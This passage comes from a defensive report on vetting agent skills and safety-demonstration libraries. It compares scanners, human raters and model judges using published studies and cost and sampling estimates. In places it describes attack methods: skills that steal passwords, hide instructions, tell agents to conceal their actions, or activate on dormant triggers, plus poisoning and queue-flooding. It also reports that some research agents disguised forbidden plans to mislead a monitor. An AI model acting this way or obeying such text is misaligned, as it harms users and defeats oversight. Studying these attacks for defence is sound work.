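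SkillSpector caught only 13 of 65 malicious skills in the same study, although it advises against installing nearly half of ClawHub. It may have run with different settings in the two cases, and the 65 came from a review of flagged skills, which favours Locate-and-Judge. But the result shows that a scanner can flag many skills and still miss most of a particular set of attacks.

### What running a skill reveals

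It can be hard to tell from reading a skill whether a script that collects a password will use it to log in to the service the user asked for or send it to a stranger. If a researcher runs the skill with a fake password and sees the password sent to an unknown address, the script is fairly clearly stealing it. Running a skill can also decode hidden commands and show what it downloads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills relied on outside material that could change the agent's behaviour, so a reviewer may read only part of what the agent will follow.

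*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this evidence helps. Its system starts with static analysis, which applies about 58,000 pattern rules to a skill. In the dynamic step, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill in a container for up to five minutes while software records its commands, network traffic and file changes. The agent is told to skip any dangerous action and note what it skipped. In the final, agentic step, several language models investigate the combined evidence, and one of them gives a verdict.

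The researchers tested four versions on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills.

| Evidence for the final step | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's text only | 54 | 21 |
| Text and pattern rules | 28 | 3 |
| Text and running the skill | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

The full system had a precision of 93% and a recall (the share of malicious skills caught) of 85%. When the models had only the text, adding the pattern rules made them label far too few skills malicious, but the rules helped once the models also had records from a run.

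Running the skill clearly improved the verdicts, but some of the gain could have come from Claude Opus 4.8 being a more capable reader than the smaller Qwen models used in the final step. Claude read the instructions before acting on them, and its notes on what it refused to do went into the evidence. Separating the two effects would require giving Claude the text without letting it run anything.

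The system could also overrule good evidence. In one case, running a research tool produced a risk score of 27.5, below the threshold of 35. The system described the tool's installation command as harmless in one finding and as an attack in another, and its final verdict was malicious, with a score of 92.

A clean run is weaker evidence that a skill is safe than a suspicious run is that it is harmful, because a harmful skill may activate only on a certain date or in response to a certain password or request. Liu and colleagues' dormant triggers suggest that this is common. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill only once and did not test their system against attackers trying to evade it.

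They don't give a price, but the final step alone averaged 156 seconds per skill on a cluster of eight graphics processors. At that speed, processing Etteib and colleagues' collection one skill at a time would take about 243 days. An operator could instead scan every skill cheaply and run only the doubtful ones, but this would miss any malicious skill that passed the scan.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

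More than half of the skills in Truong-Le and colleagues' test were malicious, so precision was much higher than it would be in a marketplace. The table below applies published error rates to 10,000 skills, assuming 100 are malicious. The first two rows use results from Yang and colleagues, and the last two use those from Truong-Le and colleagues. Because the two groups used different test sets, small differences between rows mean little.

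| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Sound skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93 | 624 |
| Cisco scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95 | 1,762 |
| Full combined system | 85 | 825 |
| Cisco scanner without a language model | 91 | 5,445 |

Even the combined system would be correct for only 9% of the skills it flagged. The best detector in the table, skill-vetter, would be correct for about 13%. It is a set of instructions that guides a coding agent through a review, and none of the marketplaces in the comparison used it.

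Locate-and-Judge uses a high threshold so that people can review every flag, even though it misses more attacks as a result. This seems sensible for researchers who want to find examples of attacks, but it suits a marketplace less well because the attacks it misses stay available to users.

Yang and colleagues also examined why detectors fail. Detectors often raised false alarms because they treated a sensitive action as malicious without checking whether the skill needed it. Some false alarms came from keyword matches, such as a harmless use of "ignore" that triggered a prompt-injection rule. In several misses, the detector had detected the malicious behaviour but rated it too low to block, or a later review stage had dismissed it. The researchers rewrote skill-vetter's prompt to address these mistakes. The tool's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, improved in eight of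 nine settings, by up to 22.7 points.

This suggests that a vetter's final decision needs as much testing as its ability to notice problems. The choice of model also matters. Tencent's scanner had an F1 score of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 on the real malicious skills that Liu and colleagues collected.

### What marketplaces do with a flag

When ClawHub introduced VirusTotal scanning, it could automatically approve skills that received a benign verdict. It put warnings on suspicious skills and blocked downloads of malicious ones, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. It also rescanned active skills every day in case an update had made them harmful.

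ClawHub now gives individual scanners less authority. OpenClaw says that ClawScan considers all the evidence, and that a static finding can't block installation alone. According to OpenClaw's *security audits* page, a finding from Tencent's scanner can't either. Tencent's scanner can't inspect compiled Python code, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains it. This simple rule is useful because an attacker gains nothing by submitting code that the scanner can't read.

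ClawHub may respond to severe findings with a hold, which hides the skill until someone has reviewed the problem. It can lift the hold if the finding was a false alarm, according to OpenClaw. Publishers can also request a new scan or appeal, according to OpenClaw's *API and trust* page. Owners may see a diagnosis of what needs to change, according to ClawHub's *Safety and Operations* page. This is fair to honest publishers, but attackers can also learn from it.

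Anthropic has a similar system for skills and plugins that people upload to Claude. If a scan finds nothing, the skill installs normally. If the scan can't fully verify a skill, the user has to acknowledge a warning before using it. A malicious verdict blocks the skill unless someone in the user's organisation with the right permission allows it. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found no scanner on SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files.

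Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that marketplaces block every skill with a critical finding until a person reviews it. This rule would have blocked 13.4% of the skills in their own scan, more than they had time to read themselves.

Scanning evidently hasn't kept every attack out of ClawHub. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. OpenClaw removed them after Unit 42 reported them. That is a small number for a marketplace of that size, but it includes only what one group found.

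### How well the comparison fits a demonstration library

Unlike skills, safety demonstrations can't execute code, so a library of them avoids some of the worst risks here but also loses some of the best evidence of malice. Among the 206 skills that ClawScan called malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. SkillSpector had flagged 75% of the skills that ClawScan called merely suspicious. ClawScan received the scanners' results before deciding, so these differences partly reflect how it weighs them. But they also suggest that ClawHub's "malicious" verdicts depend largely on detecting harmful files, which a library of text wouldn't contain.

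Attacks in agent skills often consist of text. In the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues studied, 84.2% of the vulnerabilities were in the main instruction file and 8.5% were in code. Some of the instructions told the agent to hide its actions from the user. A judge that vets such instructions has much the same task as one that vets a candidate demonstration, and in both cases the text may manipulate the judge.

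Testing a candidate demonstration on the protected model measures a change in how often the model refuses or complies, which is usually less clear evidence than a stolen password. Concerns about dormant triggers apply more directly to demonstrations, since a short test may not include the queries that retrieve a bad one.

Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub projects. A stranger could have registered the old names and replaced the contents after the skills had passed a scan. A library that stores its own copy of each approved example doesn't have this problem.

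Attackers can submit in bulk to either a skill marketplace or a demonstration library. A single publisher was behind 85 of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, and those 85 shared 26 identical lines. A vetter that compares submissions could find such a group even if each member looks acceptable alone. However, honest batches in a demonstration library also share much of their text, so similarity should only prompt a closer look.

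The biggest difference between a skill marketplace and a demonstration library may be that a marketplace can warn its users. ClawScan called 124 skills suspicious for each one it called malicious, and ClawHub can let users decide about the suspicious ones. A demonstration library has no user to read a warning before the model sees the example, so its developer would have to admit doubtful candidates, reject them, or hold them for more tests or human review. If doubtful candidates were as common as on ClawHub and the developer rejected them all, the library would lose 38% of its candidates, probably including many of the unusual examples it needs most.

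## Human curation compared with automated vetting

A developer who doesn't trust an agent to decide on a doubtful candidate can hold it for a person to review, but this helps only if the person decides better than the agent would. People also write the labels that researchers use to test judges, so human mistakes can make a judge look better or worse than it is.

### How often people agree about safety

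In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language-model judge labelled the same 1,050 pairs of requests and responses. The two people agreed on 92.6% of the pairs. But one called 161 pairs harmful and the other 103, which implies that they agreed on only 93 (54%) of the 171 pairs that at least one of them called harmful.

Most of the pairs were safe, so two people could agree fairly often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

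κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Here p_e is about 0.78, so κ is 0.66. The judge agreed with the first person more closely than the two people agreed with each other.

The table compares this result with three others.

| Material | Who is compared | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,050 request–response pairs | Two people | 0.66 |
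| 225 borderline requests | Pairs of people | 0.55 |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | Pairs of automated judges | 0.47–0.66 |
| Persuasive jailbreaks in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi | People and a judge | 0.81–0.84 |

The borderline requests come from *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which used cases that a strong safety classifier had misclassified. The comparison of judges comes from *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), and the last row comes from *IndicSafeEval* (2026). In that study, the people and the judge followed the same written policy and scoring guide, which probably helped them agree. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because κ also depends on how difficult the cases are and how many of them are harmful.

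People agree less on difficult responses. For *BabelSafe* (2026), ten people checked each item against a stated safety rule. Their individual answers matched the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% for responses written to fall close to the line between safe and unsafe. A language model produced the labels, so some of the mismatches could be the model's mistakes.

Imperfect human labels can still be useful. *Paved with True Intents* reports that a classifier's average F1 score rose from 0.800 to 0.811 when labels from the study's annotators replaced a dataset's original labels.

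### Careless errors and real disagreements

Some disagreement between raters comes from careless work. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues asked 123 people to rate the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. They discarded the ratings of 19 people (15%) for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

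The majority verdict of the remaining raters still differed from the safety experts' label on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. By the experts' standard, most of the errors a crowd made in vetting a library would therefore be admitting unsafe demonstrations. Adding more raters wouldn't help much, since each conversation already had about a hundred. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so they may have applied a company standard that the crowd didn't share.

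Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for the reasons behind such disagreements. They fitted simple rules to each DICES rater's labels, such as "unsafe if the user does this and the chatbot does that", and compared them with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some raters had judged the whole conversation, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's response. A vetter who made this mistake with a demonstration library would reject nearly every sound candidate, because each contains a risky request. Clearer instructions and a few practice cases might fix it.

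Other disagreements came from gaps in the policy. Some raters called a response unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts called these responses safe, but the raters' objections were reasonable. A developer should decide whether such responses belong in the library before asking a person or an agent to vet them.

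People who understand the policy can also disagree about what is harmful. In one conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. Raters with a college education tended to call this unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less tended to call it safe. A majority vote would produce a decision but hide the disagreement.

Vetting with a model still involves these choices. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label responses about drugs and weapons, each pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, the safety classifier ShieldGemma flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial crime than about some other subjects, and was more sensitive to chemical and radiological weapons. A developer who replaces one automatic vetter with another may therefore change the library's policy without meaning to.

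### What people chose for a safety dataset

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, released in 2022, shows what can happen when people choose safety examples without a clear standard. Developers have used it to train more than 200 models. For the harmless part, crowdworkers tried to get harmful responses from a model, then marked the more harmful of two responses. The other became the preferred, "harmless" choice.

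Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, labelled a random 10% of the 42,000 preferred conversations by hand. They judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to give a useful answer, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful.

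The workers had no definition of harm and often had to choose between two bad responses, so carelessness probably wasn't the main cause. Picking the less harmful response can be good enough for preference training, where a model learns that one response is better than another, but a safety demonstration has to be good enough to copy. If a developer had stored the preferred responses as demonstrations, more than two in five would have been harmful. A vetter therefore needs a fixed standard and the option to reject every response, even when the vetter is an agent picking the best of several drafts.

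The audit also found requests that weren't risky, such as a question about whether time flows only forward. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the dataset than in the helpful part, a pattern that nobody could see in a single entry. Chehbouni and colleagues found that training on the dataset can make models over-refuse more for some demographic groups than for others.

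### People and models on the same items

No published study seems to have compared people and agents vetting the same safety demonstrations. The closest detailed comparison is in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), in which 475 people recruited online and a model with a search engine fact-checked the same 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The model was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%.

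Taking a majority vote over about five ratings per sentence raised human accuracy to 80.6%. If the five people's errors were independent, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. So people make some of the same mistakes too, probably because some sentences are hard for everyone.

The people were still useful where the model was unsure. Jain and colleagues ran the model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often it gave its most common answer. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, a gain of about 30 correct answers. They chose the 62% threshold from the best performers on the same data, so the gain might be a bit smaller on new sentences.

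Professionals may do better than people recruited online. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared models with professional reviewers who check whether content is suitable for advertisers. The reviewers were more accurate than the models, particularly on complex or nuanced cases. But a senior member of the reviewers' own team measured their accuracy by checking a sample of their work, which may have favoured them.

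Neither study tested new jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did test judges on unusual responses, but it used human labels as the correct answers, so it can't show how often the labelers were wrong. The labelers also saw each request without the attacker's changes. A library's curator would have to read the disguised request and decide whether the response fits it, which is probably harder.

### Time, cost and harmful text

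The earlier estimates for reading a library assumed half a minute per response, which may be too little. Aroyo and colleagues' raters took a median of two minutes per conversation, although they had many questions to answer about each one. Jain and colleagues' raters completed about 25 sentences an hour. At two minutes each, it would take over three hours to read the 100 examples that SCR adds for a new attack, and nearly 1,700 hours to read its 50,000 initial entries.

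Two minutes of human review per candidate would cost 40 cents at the $12 an hour that BabelSafe's annotators received, or $5 with a specialist at $150 an hour. Holzbauer and colleagues used a model to check a skill's surrounding project for about a cent. A red-teaming agent that tests the protected model would cost more than that check.

People who vet a library also have to read a lot of unpleasant material. The crowdworkers' requests in the Helpful and Harmless dataset ranged from jokes to violent crime and bestiality. Reading such material all day could be distressing, and a model could reduce how much of it a person has to see. But companies that host models may object to receiving it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because submitting harmful requests for judging often got accounts suspended. A developer may therefore need to run its own vetting model or make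 an arrangement with a provider.

It's hard to compare how easily people and agents can be manipulated, because nobody seems to have tried the same attacks on both. Hidden instructions and stray symbols that exploit how a model reads text would probably have little effect on a person. A false but plausible report of a new jailbreak could fool either. An attacker might also influence a person indirectly, by fooling the agent that advises them.

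### Agents and researchers on alignment failures

A study from August 2026 gives stronger evidence of what agents can do, but on a different task. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours, from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea.

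For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only one. The study also disqualified methods that clearly reduced general knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction following.

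The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while ideas from six researchers closed 20% on average. The agents' best method performed only 20% better than the best of those six.

Anthropic cautions that the comparison isn't really direct, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. It sees the result more as evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of their lead may be luck.

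Each agent cost about $4 an hour and each researcher $150, but comparing hourly rates exaggerates the saving. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the computers that train the models, while eight hours of a researcher's time would cost $1,200. The agents would have cost about $130 by the time they typically overtook the best human idea.

Fixing a measured failure is easier to automate than deciding which examples to admit. The benchmark showed the agents whether each attempt had worked, so they could discard 149 poor methods and keep one good one. A vetter has to decide on every candidate and often never learns which decisions were wrong, and its false admissions stay in the library. Nobody outside the experiment was trying to mislead the agents. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also note that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new to have a benchmark, which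 is often the case for a library when a new jailbreak appears. The study is therefore stronger evidence for using agents to improve a batch of demonstrations against a known attack than for letting them control admission.

One part of the experiment did resemble vetting. Before an agent could run a method, a monitor read the code and rejected it if, for example, it used benchmark data. A later check of all 1,601 methods flagged 39 (2.4%) for cheating. Most of the agents responsible had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the monitor by disguising a forbidden plan. None of the eight produced a method that ranked in the top three for its failure.

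This is fairly reassuring, although the monitor and the later check ran on the same model as the agents and may have shared their blind spots. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the agents still tended to reveal it in their written reasoning, and warns that future models may not do so. An agent that drafts safety demonstrations might similarly try to mislead the vetter. The monitor approved only the exact code it had read, so any edit required a new approval. A library could easily adopt the same rule for its entries.

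### When reviewers follow the machine

If an agent recommends a decision and a person confirms it, the person may add less than the developer expects. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labeled quotes from community discussions by theme, some with labels suggested by a model and others without help.

Without suggestions, a majority of people chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw its suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the increase. People who saw suggestions were also more confident, but they took 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 without help, though some of the extra time may have gone on rating the suggestions.

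The task had no clear right answers, so some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. Still, the effect made the model look much better. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who measures an agent by how rarely reviewers overrule it could overestimate it in the same way. Some candidates should therefore go to reviewers who can't see the agent's verdict.

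The information shown to human reviewers affects how accurate they are. Jain and colleagues tested ten ways of helping people rate the sentences their model was unsure about. Showing people the model's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations worked better, raising the combined accuracy of people and model from 89.3% to 91.3%. But as the raters gained experience, even this help stopped working, and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

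For a demonstration library, the equivalent would be to show a reviewer the protected model's answers with and without the candidate demonstration, but not the agent's recommendation. The agent could still influence the reviewer by choosing which answers to show, so separate software should select some of the answers at random.

### Which candidates people should read

People could review only the candidates on which two judges disagree. In the earlier example, two judges each missed 2 of 20 harmful candidates and wrongly rejected 49 of 980 sound ones, and they shared 60% of their errors. They would disagree on about 41 of the 1,000 candidates, fewer than two of them harmful. A person could read these in under an hour and a half.

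If the person reviewing disagreements made no mistakes, the library would still admit 1.2 harmful candidates on average, the same as if either judge could veto a candidate, but false rejections would fall from 69 to 29. This review can't catch harmful candidates that both judges approve, so its main benefit is that fewer sound candidates are rejected.

People could also review every candidate that involves a new type of attack. This seems sensible because judges are least reliable on new attacks, and bad entries about them can do the most harm. But identifying an attack as new has to rely on something other than the agent's own confidence.

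*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) treats the choice as a question of cost. It trains a second model to predict when a content-moderation model will be wrong, and sends a case to a person when the expected cost of a mistake outweighs the cost of review. Since people also make mistakes, a library could use the rule

(q − e) × L > h,

where q is the chance that the agent is wrong, e the chance that the person is wrong, L the cost of a wrong decision and h the cost of a review. If a review costs 40 cents, a wrong decision costs $10 and the person is wrong 10% of the time, review is worthwhile when the agent's chance of error exceeds 14%. If the person is no more reliable than the agent, review isn't worthwhile at any price.

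False alarms can overwhelm any of these arrangements. Suppose 1,000 candidates arrive each week, the agent flags 38% of them (the share ClawHub's judge called suspicious), and reviewers have ten hours a week in total. At two minutes each, they can read 300 of the 380 flagged candidates. After 13 weeks, the backlog will be 1,040 candidates, or about three and a half weeks' work. Reviewers can run short of time in practice too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious payloads but didn't have time to check every flag. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start to dismiss flags too quickly, though there seems to be little direct evidence of this for safety demonstrations.

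An attacker could flood the review queue. If the software admits candidates that have waited too long, the attacker can submit a lot of suspicious junk and then a bad example, which gets in without review. If the software rejects late candidates, the same junk can keep out sound examples of a new attack. It's probably better to keep candidates waiting, limit how many each contributor can have in the queue, and review new types of attack first.

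### What a clean random sample shows

A random sample of admitted entries can catch mistakes that both judges made, which a review of disagreements would miss. Suppose a person reads 300 random entries from a large library, which takes about ten hours, and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of the entries is bad, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

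The 95% upper bound on the share of bad entries is about 1%, which would still allow nearly 500 in a library of 50,000.

The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every bad entry. If the reader catches only a share s of them, the bound becomes roughly 1% divided by s. In the study of 1,050 pairs, the second person marked as harmful only 58% of the pairs that the first person had marked. If the first person was right, an audit by the second would give a bound of about 1.7%. If the reader never recognises some kind of bad entry, the audit gives no bound on how common that kind is.

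Even with a perfect reader, the 1% is a limit on bad entries and not on harmful answers. Suppose an attacker has planted sixteen bad entries aimed at one kind of query, like those in the earlier SCR example. A sample of 300 has only about a 9% chance of including any of them, but almost every matching query could retrieve them. The share of answers that they make harmful is

v × g,

where v is the share of queries that match the bad entries and g the chance that a matching query then gets a harmful answer. The size of the library doesn't appear in this formula. An attacker who planted the entries also knows which queries match, and can send nothing else.

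A developer could instead sample queries. If a person reads the examples retrieved by 300 random queries from the system's logs and finds no bad ones, then at most about 1% of ordinary queries retrieve a bad example, again with 95% confidence. This would mean reading up to 1,200 examples, though probably fewer because some would repeat. Sampling queries is a better measure of the risk to ordinary users, but it could still miss a query that only the attacker sends.

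To find small groups of bad entries, the developer has to look where they could do damage. Software could group entries by style, and a person could read every entry in the groups that are new or that come mostly from one contributor. If the sixteen bad entries were among 100 additions for a new attack, a reviewer could read all 100 in just over three hours and would see all sixteen.
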